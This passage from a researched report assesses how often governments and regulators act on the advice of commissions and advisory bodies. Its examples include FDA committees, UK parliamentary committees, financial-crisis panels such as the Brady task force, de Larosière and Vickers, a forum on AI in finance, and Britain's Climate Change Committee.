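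The Robb-Silberman case shows that a panel can bring about reform even when its sponsor mainly wanted relief from criticism. It does not show how often this happens, and Tama opened his book with it because it is a clear example. President Lyndon Johnson appointed the Kerner Commission after the Detroit riots of 1967, so it also had a crisis and an executive sponsor, but no significant change in policy followed. Its report sold more than two million copies and blamed white society for conditions in the ghettos, which implied that Johnson's own social programmes were not working. By contrast, the narrow mandate that Democrats had complained about let Bush adopt Robb-Silberman's proposals without admitting fault, which may have made the report easier for him to act on.

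### Committees that advise again and again

#### Drug approvals

The FDA follows its advisers far more often than presidents or Congress follow commissions. In 2023 it had 34 standing committees of physicians, statisticians and other outsiders, and it can ask a committee to vote on whether to approve a drug. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) compared votes on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's later decisions and found that they matched 88% of the time. Another study, covering 2008 to 2015, had found a match 78% of the time.

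Here too the date of the count matters. The table shows the new drugs on which the agency and its advisers disagreed.

| | One year after the vote | By 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Advisers against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |

After a year the FDA looks stricter than its advisers. By 2022 it looks more lenient, because it had approved most of the drugs it had at first held back, along with more of those the advisers had opposed. (The last column leaves out six drugs that a committee supported at a second vote.) The overall rate of agreement is nearly the same at both points, so a researcher's choice of cutoff mainly affects which side appears more cautious.

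The 88% does not measure how often the committees changed the outcome. The FDA's own reviewers and the committee look at the same clinical trials, and a drug with strong results will persuade both. Agency staff also present their view at the meeting and write the questions on which members vote. A study of votes from 1997 to 2006 found that drugs with larger majorities in favor were more likely to be approved and were approved faster. Influential advisers could produce this pattern, but so could good drugs that impressed both the committee and the agency.

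The FDA also chooses when to ask for advice. In 2011 committees reviewed 59% of the new drugs that it went on to approve, and in 2021 they reviewed 6%, or three drugs. As noted earlier, the agency tends to call a panel when the political stakes are high. That should make disagreement more common, so this selection does not necessarily inflate the rate at which it follows advice. But the FDA now makes most of its approval decisions without outside advice.

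The FDA can face strong criticism when it overrules its advisers. In 2020, 11 advisers considered whether the main trial offered by the maker of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, was adequate evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, provoking an intense outcry. Because the advisers vote publicly, disagreements are easy to see, which gives officials some reason to avoid them.

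Almost none of this research assesses whether the advice was good. Susan Moffitt's analysis of drugs approved between 1986 and 2009 is an exception because it covers patients' safety, not just whether the FDA followed its advisers' suggestions. Moffitt found fewer safety problems after a drug went on sale if the agency had consulted a committee whose members had few or no conflicts of interest. This is a correlation, since the agency may have consulted such committees on drugs that differed in other ways.

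#### Parliamentary committees

British select committees are a useful comparison, although they are not strictly advisory groups, because their members sit in Parliament and the government does not appoint them. They can only make recommendations, they report year after year, and the government answers them in writing, so researchers can code the replies.

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell tracked the recommendations of seven House of Commons committees from 1997 to 2010. The government accepted 40% of those clearly aimed at it and implemented about 44% of those whose outcome the researchers could measure. Unlike in the drone example, implementation was slightly higher than acceptance. This may be because the two percentages cover different sets of recommendations, but governments do sometimes reject a proposal in public and carry it out later. An earlier study of environmental policy by Derek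 Hawes found that governments accepted 60% of recommendations.

*An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament* found that the government was more likely to reject recommendations that asked for larger changes. The study covers 20 inquiries between 2005 and 2017 into how existing laws were working. Because some recommendations asked for several things at once, it split them into 504 separate calls for action. It graded each one by the scale of change requested and by the government's answer, from outright rejection to outright acceptance. Most asked for smaller changes. Benton and Russell suspected that some committees write modest recommendations to look influential. Some real committees may therefore make easy proposals like the 20 in the drone example.

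Departments accept nearly 90% of recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, compared with 40% for other committees, according to Elston and Zhang in *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?* They tracked all 524 actions that the government had accepted from the committee's reports of 2010 to 2012, using progress reports that the Treasury published up to November 2020. Departments reported implementing 93.7% of these actions, and the government later withdrew its acceptance of 2.7%.

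Departments judged for themselves whether they had carried out a request, and Elston and Zhang found signs that some had been too generous. The committee had asked the Department of Health to clarify its rules on personal budgets for social care and to set up a complaints process. The department moved its deadline three times, to April 2016, then declared the action complete without the promised appeals system, offering only further work on appeals by 2020. When asked to release the information it used to assess local flood plans, the environment department pointed to material that was already public and closed the request. Elston and Zhang did not have the resources to compare every request with what the government delivered, so nobody knows how far the 93.7% would fall under an outside check.

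Even after a generous discount, the committee would be well ahead of the others, and its lead has plausible explanations. The National Audit Office does its preparatory research. Each department's most senior civil servant is personally answerable to it for public money, and the Treasury shares the committee's interest in thrift. Since 2012 the government has also regularly published what it has done about each accepted recommendation. The committee's subject helps too, because departments were quickest and most thorough with changes to their own internal management and guidance, which need no legislation and offend few voters.

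#### What the advisers themselves think

GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1998) reports a survey of 900 members of federal committees, of whom 607 gave usable replies. About 84% of those agreed that agencies considered their committee's advice. This is weak evidence of influence, because officials can consider advice and still reject it, and people who give their time to a committee have reason to believe that somebody listens. GAO did not check the answers against what the agencies had done. The sample also included many members of panels that score grant applications, whose work has little in common with advising on policy.

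In the same survey, agencies named 26 committees that they wanted to close but that Congress required. Seventeen of these had held no meetings and spent nothing in fiscal year 1997, and three more had spent a little without meeting. A success rate based on recommendations leaves out groups that never made any. Tama's data set also omits such groups, since it contains only commissions that reported.

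### Which findings apply to technology panels

A standing committee's high rate depends heavily on the kind of question it gets. When a drug company applies for approval, the FDA must decide yes or no, and the committee votes just when an official needs that answer. Most technology panels aren't advising on a pending decision. Their sponsors ask what to do about a broad subject, and can always choose to do nothing. The FDA's 88% would be a reasonable guide for a panel advising a regulator on whether to license a particular model of drone, but not for a panel asked for a national drone strategy.

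The Public Accounts Committee's rate does not apply to technology panels either, but its method of follow-up could. Any sponsor can publish a dated account of each recommendation it has accepted, and an outside body could check the entries. Britain's Climate Change Committee is more like a technology panel than the FDA's committees are, and the government must by law reply to its yearly progress reports.

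Tama's percentages apply only to US national security commissions. He expects crisis commissions on domestic issues and in other countries to be influential too, but he did not test this. He also gives a reason to expect lower rates elsewhere. Reorganising an intelligence agency does not directly affect most people's lives, whereas the 2010 commission on the federal debt proposed tax rises and spending cuts that were bound to provoke opposition. Only 11 of its 18 members backed the final proposals. Technology panels often recommend rules for private companies, which can lobby against them. To impose such rules, a president usually needs Congress or a regulator with the right powers.

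The reasoning behind Tama's three conditions applies to technology panels better than the numbers do, because it concerns the difficulty of changing any settled arrangement. Panels on new technology usually have no crisis behind them, and one that a legislature creates with a broad mandate meets none of the conditions. Hart-Rudman also had a broad mandate and no crisis behind it, but its main proposal succeeded because it was ready when a disaster came. A technology panel might achieve something similar by leaving behind a specific proposal that a legislator could take up after an accident, although until then the panel would count as a failure in any tally of adopted recommendations.

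## What did earlier advisory groups on finance achieve?

Governments have asked outsiders for advice on unfamiliar financial products for decades, long enough to see what became of the advice. They asked about computer-driven selling in the 1980s, derivatives in the 1990s and, in the 2000s, mortgage debt that banks had repackaged and resold. Bankers formed two of the groups described here to advise their own industry.

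### Trading halts after the crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell 22.6%. Some of the heaviest selling came from portfolio insurers, who sold shares and futures mechanically as prices dropped. On 5 November President Ronald Reagan created a task force and gave it 60 days to find out what had happened and how to prevent a repeat. Nicholas Brady, who ran the investment bank Dillon Read, chaired it. The other four members were also businessmen, including a former head of IBM. Firms including Goldman Sachs and Salomon Brothers lent staff for free.

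The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) argued in its report of 8 January that shares, share options and stock index futures were one market, although different agencies and exchanges oversaw them. It wanted one agency, probably the Federal Reserve, to coordinate the rules that affected all three. It also wanted unified clearing (the process that settles trades), consistent margins (the deposits traders must put up) and shared information systems. During the crash, exchanges had suspended trading at different times as their systems failed and they ran out of buyers. The task force therefore proposed "circuit breakers", halts agreed in advance that would stop trading in every market at once when prices fell far enough.

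Reagan gave the report to a working group of officials from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators. In May 1988 they endorsed halting trading for one hour after a fall of 250 points and for two hours after 400, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*. They did not back the idea of one coordinating agency, a role that Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan did not want, and they could not agree on margins. Brady told the newspaper that they had got "about 80% of what is needed". They had fully backed one of the five recommendations and partly backed the one on clearing.

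The exchanges adopted circuit breakers in October 1988, nine months after the report. They could do so by changing their own rules, with the regulators' approval, whereas creating a single agency would have needed an act of Congress and taken power from existing regulators. The securities dealers' association, the NASD (1988), told the Senate that it opposed a single agency. Brady had to wait until 1992, when he was treasury secretary, for Congress to give the Federal Reserve authority over margins on stock index futures. The Federal Reserve then delegated that authority to the futures regulator.

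Circuit breakers clearly resulted from the task force's advice, but neglect nearly made them useless. The officials had expected quarterly reviews to keep the trigger levels at about 12% and 20% of the index. Instead, the exchanges left the levels unchanged until 1997, while share prices rose severalfold.

| Rules in force | Fall that halted trading | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 points | about 12% and 19% |
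| July 1996 | 250 and 400 points | about 4.5% and 7% |
| October 1997 | 350 and 550 points | about 4.5% and 7% |
| April 1998 | set as percentages | 10%, 20% and 30% |
| 2012 revision | set as percentages | 7%, 13% and 20% |

Trading stopped under these rules for the first time on 27 October 1997, after a fall of 4.5%. It resumed half an hour later, but prices fell to the next trigger within 24 minutes and the market closed early. Staff of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), the successor to Reagan's group of officials, found that the markets had been coping well and that the halts were unnecessary. They also suspected, but could not prove from a single day, that the second trigger had made matters worse because investors hurried to sell before the market shut.

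The halts had a harder test in March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 led to 15-minute halts on four days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and their industry advisers, concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without harm. The group was assessing its own rules, and the calm was sometimes brief. On 9 March shares recovered a little after the halt, then closed lower than when it began. But there was no repeat of the disorderly shutdowns of 1987, which the task force had set out to prevent.

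### New supervisors for the European Union

In October 2008, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the president of the European Commission, José Manuel Barroso, asked Jacques de Larosière to lead a group on financial supervision. De Larosière had run the International Monetary Fund and the French central bank. Most of the other seven members had been central bankers, finance ministers or regulators. At the time, national authorities supervised banks that operated across the continent, and three EU committees could only advise.

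In February 2009 the de Larosière Group proposed turning those committees into three European authorities, for banking, insurance and securities, with power to settle disputes between national supervisors. It also proposed a council of central bankers to watch for risks to the whole financial system, since supervisors had focused too much on individual firms. The Commission broadly endorsed the report within a week. The law creating the council, named the European Systemic Risk Board, passed in November 2010, and the three authorities opened in January 2011, at the start of the period the group had suggested.

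Few advisory groups have had their influence documented as clearly as the de Larosière group. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) traces the European Systemic Risk Board to the group's recommendation. It also lists calls for better EU supervision that the parliament had been making since 2000, before the group existed. The group contributed a design that national governments could accept quickly because it left daily supervision with them. De Larosière was satisfied that finance ministers had approved "most of the recommendations" but thought that they could have gone further, according to Agence Europe's *Jacques De Larosière thinks Council compromise on financial supervision could have gone* (2010).

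The Systemic Risk Board, one product of this advisory group, is itself mostly an adviser, since it can only issue warnings and recommendations. But it has a stronger position than most advisers because an authority that receives one of its recommendations must act on it or justify not acting, and the board checks the responses.

The group's independence is open to question. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained in *Commission takes financial advice from "independent" bankers* that four of the eight members had close links to giant financial companies. One, Onno Ruding, was a paid adviser to Citigroup. Commission officials also served as the group's secretariat, which may help explain why the Commission endorsed the result so quickly. It is unclear from the advice whether these links influenced it. Binding European powers did not obviously favour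 the industry, but large cross-border banks stood to gain from more uniform rules.

Governments at first followed the group's advice not to let the European Central Bank supervise individual banks. The group feared that the central bank would face political pressure during rescues and that supervision would conflict with its main task of keeping prices stable. In 2012, with the euro in danger, leaders decided that the central bank should supervise them after all, and it began in November 2014. The group had said that EU-wide supervision might become viable if the union moved towards greater political integration, so by then its advice was perhaps more outdated than wrong.

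### Britain's ring-fence

The British government had to rescue several banks in 2008, partly because the same companies held households' deposits and traded on world markets. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who formed a coalition in May 2010, disagreed about whether to break the banks up. In June they appointed the Independent Commission on Banking under John Vickers, an economist who had headed the competition regulator, and gave it until September 2011 to report. The other members were a former chief executive of Barclays, a former head of investment banking at JPMorgan, a former gas regulator and the Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf.

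The Independent Commission on Banking proposed a "ring-fence" rather than a complete split between retail and investment banking, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Independent Commission on Banking final report* (2011) explains. A banking group could keep its investment bank but would have to put its British retail business into a separate subsidiary with its own capital. If the trading side lost heavily, the authorities could let it fail while cash machines and current accounts kept working. The commission also wanted large banks to hold more capital than the new international standards required, and gave them until early 2019 to comply (Clifford Chance's *UK Independent Commission on Banking Publishes Final Report* (2011)).

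In December 2011 the government said it would carry out most of the recommendations, according to Shearman & Sterling's *The Vickers Report and the UK Government's Response* (2012). It rejected the commission's tougher limit on total borrowing by the biggest retail banks. Parliament passed the ring-fence into law in December 2013, and it took effect on 1 January 2019, on the commission's timetable. Few panels see their main proposal become law with so few changes. The commission had helped its case by publishing an interim report five months before the final one, which gave banks and ministers time to object before the advice was final.

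The long timetable also gave the banks time to argue that other reforms had made the ring-fence unnecessary. The 2013 Act required an independent review, and in 2022 its panel, under the former fund manager Keith Skeoch, recommended exempting banks that did little investment banking. Ministers acted on that, and in 2025 they raised the threshold for the rules from £25 billion to £35 billion of core deposits. In June 2026 the government proposed to relax the rules again, hoping to unlock $108 billion of investment (Prickett (2026), in *U.K. seeks to unlock $108B investment by relaxing banking ring-fencing rules*). Banks were still pressing for an overhaul in July, when the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was due to set out her next steps (Norman (2026), in *Reeves to make next steps on ring-fencing at Mansion House*). The ring-fence, the commission's main result, is still in place, but its scope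 is narrower than in 2019, and no British bank failure has yet shown whether it works.

### Bankers advising bankers

#### The Group of Thirty on derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. Companies use derivatives to insure against price changes, and traders use them to bet on those changes. By the end of 1992, contracts worth at least $12.1 trillion on paper were outstanding, and regulators had begun to worry in public, although no crash had happened. The Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, officials and academics led by former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, sponsored a study of derivatives. A committee of practitioners carried it out, and it appeared in July 1993.

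Twenty of its 24 recommendations were for dealers and their customers, on how to manage risk. Firms should value their contracts at market prices every day, test how they would fare in a crisis, and keep the people who measure risk independent of the traders who take it. The other four were for governments and avoided the most disputed issues, such as new capital requirements. The committee thought officials could deal with their concerns "within present regulatory structures and approaches" (American Banker's *Rise in derivatives poses no fundamental risks to market, study says*).

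Banks changed how they managed derivatives risk. In a later survey by the Group of Thirty, 58% of dealers said they had applied the recommendations and another 30% planned to within a year (American Banker's *Dealers, customers finding ways to manage derivatives risk, surveys show*). Nearly 95% of the 274 firms that responded were using stress tests or expected to soon, whereas only 19% had shown interest in 1993 (American Banker's *Derivatives monitoring said to be improving*). The firms were reporting on themselves to the group that had given the advice, and the figures include plans as well as current practice. Even so, few government commissions can show a comparable change in so short a time.

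Nobody could make firms follow the advice, and some did not. The British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 after it let Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, settle his own trades, which allowed him to hide his losses. Separating trading from settlement was a basic control, in keeping with the 1993 report.

#### Three reports from the Policy Group

In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had borrowed heavily to trade derivatives, nearly failed, and 14 banks paid $3.6 billion to rescue it. In January 1999, 12 large banks formed the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group. They had just learned how little they knew about one of their counterparties, the firms on the other side of their contracts. Gerald Corrigan of Goldman Sachs, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, helped to lead the group throughout. It published reports in June 1999,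 July 2005 and August 2008.

The 2005 report is the most likely to have had an effect. It warned that dealers in credit derivatives, which pay out if a borrower defaults, were so far behind in confirming trades that some firms could not be sure who owed them what. That September the New York Federal Reserve called in 14 dealers and demanded a plan, and the dealers cleared most of the backlog within about a year. The industry had identified the problem, but the dealers let it grow until their supervisors intervened.

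The 2008 report came out on 6 August, in the middle of the crisis. It contained 60 proposals, including one to bring more assets onto banks' balance sheets, and some called it a "remarkable confession", according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group III Issues Report on Containing Systemic Risk*. *CRMPG calls for daily counterparty risk reports*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, noted that the group largely repeated guidance that firms had already received. One proposal was that banks should be able to work out their exposure to any counterparty within hours. Corrigan urged firms to begin at once but admitted that some reforms would take well over a year (Langton (2008), in *U.S. panel calls for new risk standards*).

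Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy 40 days after the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group published *Containing Systemic Risk*. Lehman's files contain what appears to be an internal sheet for tracking the firm's status against the report, so somebody there had taken it seriously, but much too late. Progress was slow elsewhere too. In January 2014 a group of supervisors from several countries reported that big banks still could not produce timely and accurate figures for their largest exposures, and so fell short of the standard their own industry had set.

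#### Did self-regulation delay the law?

In its May 1994 report *Financial Derivatives*, GAO, Congress's auditor, credited the Group of Thirty with proposing benchmarks but found no comprehensive rules requiring dealers to follow good practice. GAO advised Congress to require federal regulation of derivatives dealers. It was particularly worried about dealers owned by securities and insurance companies, because federal regulators barely oversaw them. Congress passed no such law. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the futures regulator, asked whether new rules were needed, and Greenspan and the treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, publicly opposed her. In December 2000 Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. It did not bring them under federal rules until the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, 16 years after GAO's advice. By then the government had rescued the insurer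 AIG, whose derivatives unit was the kind of dealer GAO had warned about.

Industry advice probably contributed to this delay. The Risk.net retrospective *Landmark development* reports that some people credit the 1993 study with staving off draconian regulation. Opponents of new rules could point to a respectable alternative that was already under way. But Greenspan distrusted regulation on principle and banks lobbied hard, so Congress might well have done nothing even if the Group of Thirty had never met.

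The industry has a reasonable defence. Practitioners understood the products better than officials did, and they changed practice in a year or two, faster than any of the laws described here. Volcker wrote that the 1993 study had "deliberately intruded little on the domain of the regulators", and the Policy Group presented its work as a complement to official oversight. Five years after the Group of Thirty's report, an official at the agency that supervises national banks still called it "a very solid template" (American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30 Credited for Keeping Industry*). Public rules did not prevent the crisis either. The de Larosière Group found that regulated financial institutions had been the largest source of problems, although it also blamed credit derivatives for adding risk that they were supposed to reduce.

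This defence works best for changes that a firm can make alone and profit from, such as better measurement of its own risks, and less well for changes that pay off only if competitors make them too. In 2008 the Policy Group asked dealers to set up a central clearing house for credit derivatives. Trading privately was lucrative, so no dealer had much reason to give it up first. Dodd-Frank made central clearing compulsory for standard contracts. Several governments later acted similarly on climate risk by writing the voluntary advice of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures into law.

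### The inquiry that reported after the law

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009 to find out what caused the crisis. Democratic leaders chose six of its members and Republican leaders four. It held public hearings, interviewed hundreds of witnesses and reported on 27 January 2011, six months after President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act.

Congress had made this almost certain. It gave the commission until December 2010 to report, but the administration published its own reform plan in June 2009, before the commission had held a hearing. Congress also asked the commission for causes, not remedies, and gave it a scope that ran from housing policy to executive pay. The commission therefore met only one of Tama's three conditions for influence, the one about a crisis.

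The members then split by party. All six Democrats signed the main report, which called the crisis avoidable and blamed lax regulation and reckless firms. Three Republicans put more weight on a worldwide credit bubble, and the fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy in a separate dissent. Politicians could cite whichever account suited their existing position on Dodd-Frank, so the report gave them little reason to change it. But the commission left a large public archive of interviews and documents, which researchers still use. Brady's task force, which had a narrower question and five members chosen by one president, had finished in about nine weeks.

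### A forum on AI in British finance

In October 2020 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, launched the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum. Banks were using machine learning to detect fraud and decide on loans, and the regulators wanted to understand it, though nothing had gone wrong. They invited members from public authorities, universities and firms that build or use AI (FCA's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum*).

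The forum's final report, published in February 2022, covered the data that AI systems learn from, the risk that a model is wrong, and who in a firm is responsible for AI. Members suggested good practices and ways regulators could support the adoption of AI, but they stressed that good practice depended on the situation and that many questions remained open (Regulation Tomorrow's *The AI Public-Private Forum final report* (2022)). That left the regulators with little they could plainly accept or reject.

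The regulators then mostly consulted further. They had announced a discussion paper along with the report (PwC's *Regulators signpost direction of travel on artificial intelligence* (2022)), and published it that October. In it they asked whether existing rules already covered AI. A year later they summarised the replies without proposing any policy. In May 2023 the Bank issued principles on how banks should manage the risks of their models, including AI, and these took effect a year later. But it had been working on model risk since before the forum met, so the forum deserves at most part of the credit. In 2025 the Bank started an AI Consortium, which again brings firms and officials together to talk. The FCA set up a scheme that lets firms test AI with its help, and said it did not plan rules specific to AI.

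The regulators argue that general rules, such as the FCA's duty on firms to deliver good outcomes for customers, apply whatever technology a firm uses, and that detailed AI rules would soon be out of date. Parliament's Treasury Committee was not persuaded. In January 2026, nearly four years after the forum reported, it criticised the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury for waiting to see what happened. It asked for AI-specific stress tests and for FCA guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI.

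## What have climate advisory bodies achieved?

Britain has the oldest climate advisory body. More than 40 countries now have one, according to *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing from CAST, a research centre on climate and society. British ministers have had to answer their climate advisers in writing since January 2010, whereas the British regulators who ran the forum on AI in finance never had to say which of its suggestions they accepted. Researchers have examined each of the ministers' answers.

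### How the Climate Change Committee works

The Climate Change Act 2008 set a legal target for cutting Britain's greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 and created the Climate Change Committee to advise on reaching it. The target was originally an 80% cut from 1990 levels. In 2019 Parliament changed it to net zero, meaning the country may emit no more than it removes from the air. The committee has nine members, including climate scientists, an engineer and a former chief economist at Shell.

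About every five years the Committee recommends a carbon budget, a cap on the country's total emissions over a five-year period that starts roughly 12 years later. The government then puts an order before Parliament, and both Houses must approve it before it becomes law, as ECIU's *Analysis* explains. Ministers may propose a different cap but must publish their reasons. Every summer the Committee reports to Parliament on whether emissions are falling fast enough and recommends policies to close any gap. Every two years it reports on adaptation, which means preparing for floods, heat and other effects of a warmer climate.

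Part 2 of the Act, *The Committee on Climate Change*, requires the minister by 15 October each year to lay before Parliament a response to "the points raised" in that year's progress report. The minister does not have to accept or reject any of them, so a description of existing policy is enough. The minister can also extend the deadline by an order that takes effect unless Parliament objects.

Ministers have used this latitude. The UK Government (2023) published its reply to the 2022 report on 30 March 2023, five and a half months after the usual date. *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023) then moved the next deadline to 31 October. In the reply due by that date, the government said it was "partly or fully acting" on 85% of the Committee's priority recommendations, mainly through existing commitments, according to edie's *Government rubbishes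 CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels*. The Committee had reported in June that credible plans covered only a quarter of the legally required emissions cuts. Both figures could be right, because a department can act on a recommendation without doing nearly enough.

The Climate Change Committee now checks what the UK government does after replying to its recommendations. In October 2025 the UK Government (2025) answered 43 recommendations addressed to it. Eight months later, the Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) found good progress on eight of them, moderate progress on 13, too little on 17 and none on four, with one too early to judge. The Committee has a reason to be strict because it is assessing the response to its own advice. It says it welcomes different policies that would cut emissions by as much, but in many areas the government had proposed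 none.

### What happened to 592 recommendations

Dudley, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, studied all 700 recommendations in the Committee's progress reports from 2009 to 2020 and matched 592 of them with a written government response. Of the other 108, 27 repeated earlier recommendations word for word and 81 concerned adaptation, on which the government had no duty to reply until 2015. They classed each response as accepting, rejecting or non-committal, then tested which features of a recommendation were associated with each type of response. Dudley's doctoral thesis, *The UK Climate Change Committee, 2009 to 2020* (2023), covers the same responses and gives the counts.

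| Response | Cutting emissions | Adaptation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Accepted in part | 100 | 22 | 122 |
| Non-committal | 153 | 26 | 179 |
| Rejected in part | 209 | 48 | 257 |
| Rejected in full | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 484 | 108 | 592 |

The government accepted 134 of the 592, or 23%. The thesis counts 12 accepted in full, which is 2% of all 592 and 9% of those accepted. The article's abstract ("of which only 2% were accepted in full") and the CAST briefing both mistakenly present the 2% as a share of the accepted recommendations, which would be about three.

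The middle categories cover a wide range of answers. The government rejected a few proposals outright, such as stricter enforcement of the motorway speed limit in 2012. More often it replied that existing policy already dealt with the problem. The researchers coded this reply as a partial rejection, although the government may have been right in some cases. A partial acceptance could mean that ministers were already acting on someone else's advice. In 2013, for example, they agreed to support poor households with electric heating but credited a separate review of fuel poverty.

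The government accepted 43% of the recommendations on cutting emissions from 2009 to 2011, but only 18% of those from 2012 to 2020. A founding member of the Committee told Dudley that the early years had been a "honeymoon period". The Act was new and had broad support, and much of the early advice concerned electricity generation. Later advice dealt more with sectors such as buildings, where change costs homeowners money and housebuilders object. In 2019, the year the net zero target became law, the government accepted one of 48 recommendations, and only in part. The Committee's chief executive, Chris Stark, remarked that ministers had "a plan for a plan", according to the Committee on Climate Change's *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019). The partly accepted recommendation was to count international aviation and shipping towards the legal targets,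 and by June 2026 the government had laid the necessary legislation before Parliament.

### Which recommendations governments accept

The odds of acceptance were 4.4 times as high for emissions recommendations that covered several sectors as for those that covered only one, such as transport. The article and the briefing describe the cross-sector recommendations as "over four times more likely" to succeed, which overstates the effect because odds are not probabilities. If a single-sector recommendation had a 20% chance of acceptance, a comparable cross-sector one would have about a 53% chance. Interviewees told Dudley that cross-sector advice was easier to accept because it was less specific and committed the government to less.

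Including a numerical target or delivery date in a recommendation on emissions cut its odds of acceptance by 59%. Officials said that such targets often implied new spending at a time of austerity, and that they reduced the government's freedom to choose how it met its carbon budgets.

Repeating a recommendation helped, but the statistical evidence for this comes only from adaptation, where the odds of acceptance were about 4.5 times as high for a repeated recommendation as for a new one. With only 108 recommendations, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 14. Dudley found no significant effect for recommendations on emissions, but the interviews suggest that repetition helps in both areas. Officials said that three months was too short to work out the consequences of a new proposal, so they often rejected it or gave no clear answer. By the time the Committee repeated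 it, they had done the work, the evidence might be stronger, and a more sympathetic minister might be in office. The reply duty may therefore lower the acceptance rate by forcing officials to answer before they are ready.

A recommendation on emissions that named a department other than the Committee's sponsor had twice the odds of rejection. Such departments, transport for example, had other priorities and could dispute that the climate targets were their responsibility. But naming the sponsor department did not significantly improve the odds of acceptance. The article still advises committees to include a clear addressee, and the Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* reports that accepted recommendations were more likely to be short, direct and clear, although the tests did not measure length or clarity. That advice may be sensible, but a better reason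 for it is that outsiders can more easily hold a government to a clear commitment.

For the same reason, a committee should be wary of raising its acceptance rate by leaving out targets. A government can agree to "strengthen support" for electric vans and later claim to have done so, whatever happens to sales. Wording also seems to matter less than politics. Dudley estimated that the features she tested explained at most 19% of the variation in responses on emissions and 36% on adaptation. Interviewees pointed to extreme weather, existing government commitments, and support from business and the public.

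### Carbon budgets

The Committee has done far better with its advice on carbon budgets, all seven of which Parliament has set at the recommended level. The seventh limits emissions for 2038–42 to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases, about 87% below 1990 levels. The minister told the Commons that the government had accepted the Committee's recommended level (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026)), and the budget became law on 24 June (Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026)).

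One official told Dudley that setting the overall target was "a lot easier than agreeing to specific policies". A carbon budget is a single number with a legal deadline, much like the yes-or-no decisions on which the FDA consults its committees. Most of the cost also falls on later governments. The sixth budget did not get a full debate in the Commons.

Britain has halved its emissions since 1990. It met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and is well on track to meet the fourth. The Committee deserves only part of the credit. The recession that began in 2008 and the pandemic both cut emissions, and almost half of the fall since 2008 came from electricity supply. In 2009 the Committee recommended reforming the electricity market, and the government agreed within three months. But a European directive on renewable energy already required a large expansion of wind and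 solar power, and one official thought the government would have reformed the market anyway. Another said the Committee was helpful in making the general case.

Britain has pledged under the Paris Agreement to cut emissions by 68% by 2030, but the Committee finds credible plans for only 44% of the reduction required. The Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concluded in *Zero sum game* (September 2026) that the consensus behind British climate policy had broken down. The Conservatives, who governed for much of the Climate Change Committee's life, have promised to repeal the Act on which its existence depends.

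### What written acceptance leaves out

The government accepted five recommendations on emissions in full, including one to start the Green Deal for non-residential buildings by January 2013. The Green Deal let owners borrow for energy-saving work and repay the loan through their energy bills. So few households took it up that the government stopped funding it in July 2015.

In 2015 and 2017 the government fully accepted advice that its next national adaptation programme should set clear priorities. In April 2026 the Committee judged the current programme (2023 to 2028) ineffective, according to the Aldersgate Group's *Green Policy Review 2026* (2026). The government accepted that finding too and promised measurable objectives for the next one.

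Canada's environment commissioner, Jerry DeMarco, described the same problem to a parliamentary committee. The commissioner is an auditor of the government's environmental record, not an advisory group, but makes recommendations that departments must answer. DeMarco's office had reviewed years of its own climate recommendations, and DeMarco said that "they were accepted but we weren't seeing that follow-through" (openparliament.ca). DeMarco added that departments carried out some recommendations more diligently than others, and suggested that the committee require action plans. Canada's emissions rose by about a fifth between 1990 and 2019, yet a British-style count of written replies would have made its government look far more receptive to advice than Britain's.

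Advice can also have influence that acceptance rates don't measure. Between 2011 and 2020, the Committee advised the government ten times to reduce the risk of overheating in buildings, and each time the government rejected the advice or gave a non-committal reply. In 2021, after several heatwaves, the government published a plan to reduce the risk. Officials also told Dudley that they had used the Committee's advice to support their bids for Treasury money. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova et al., 2021) examined every mention of the Committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. It found that all the major parties used the Committee's analysis, often to hold ministers to account, and that the Committee's influence grew over the decade. The government came to accept less of its advice over the same period.

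### A task force whose advice became law

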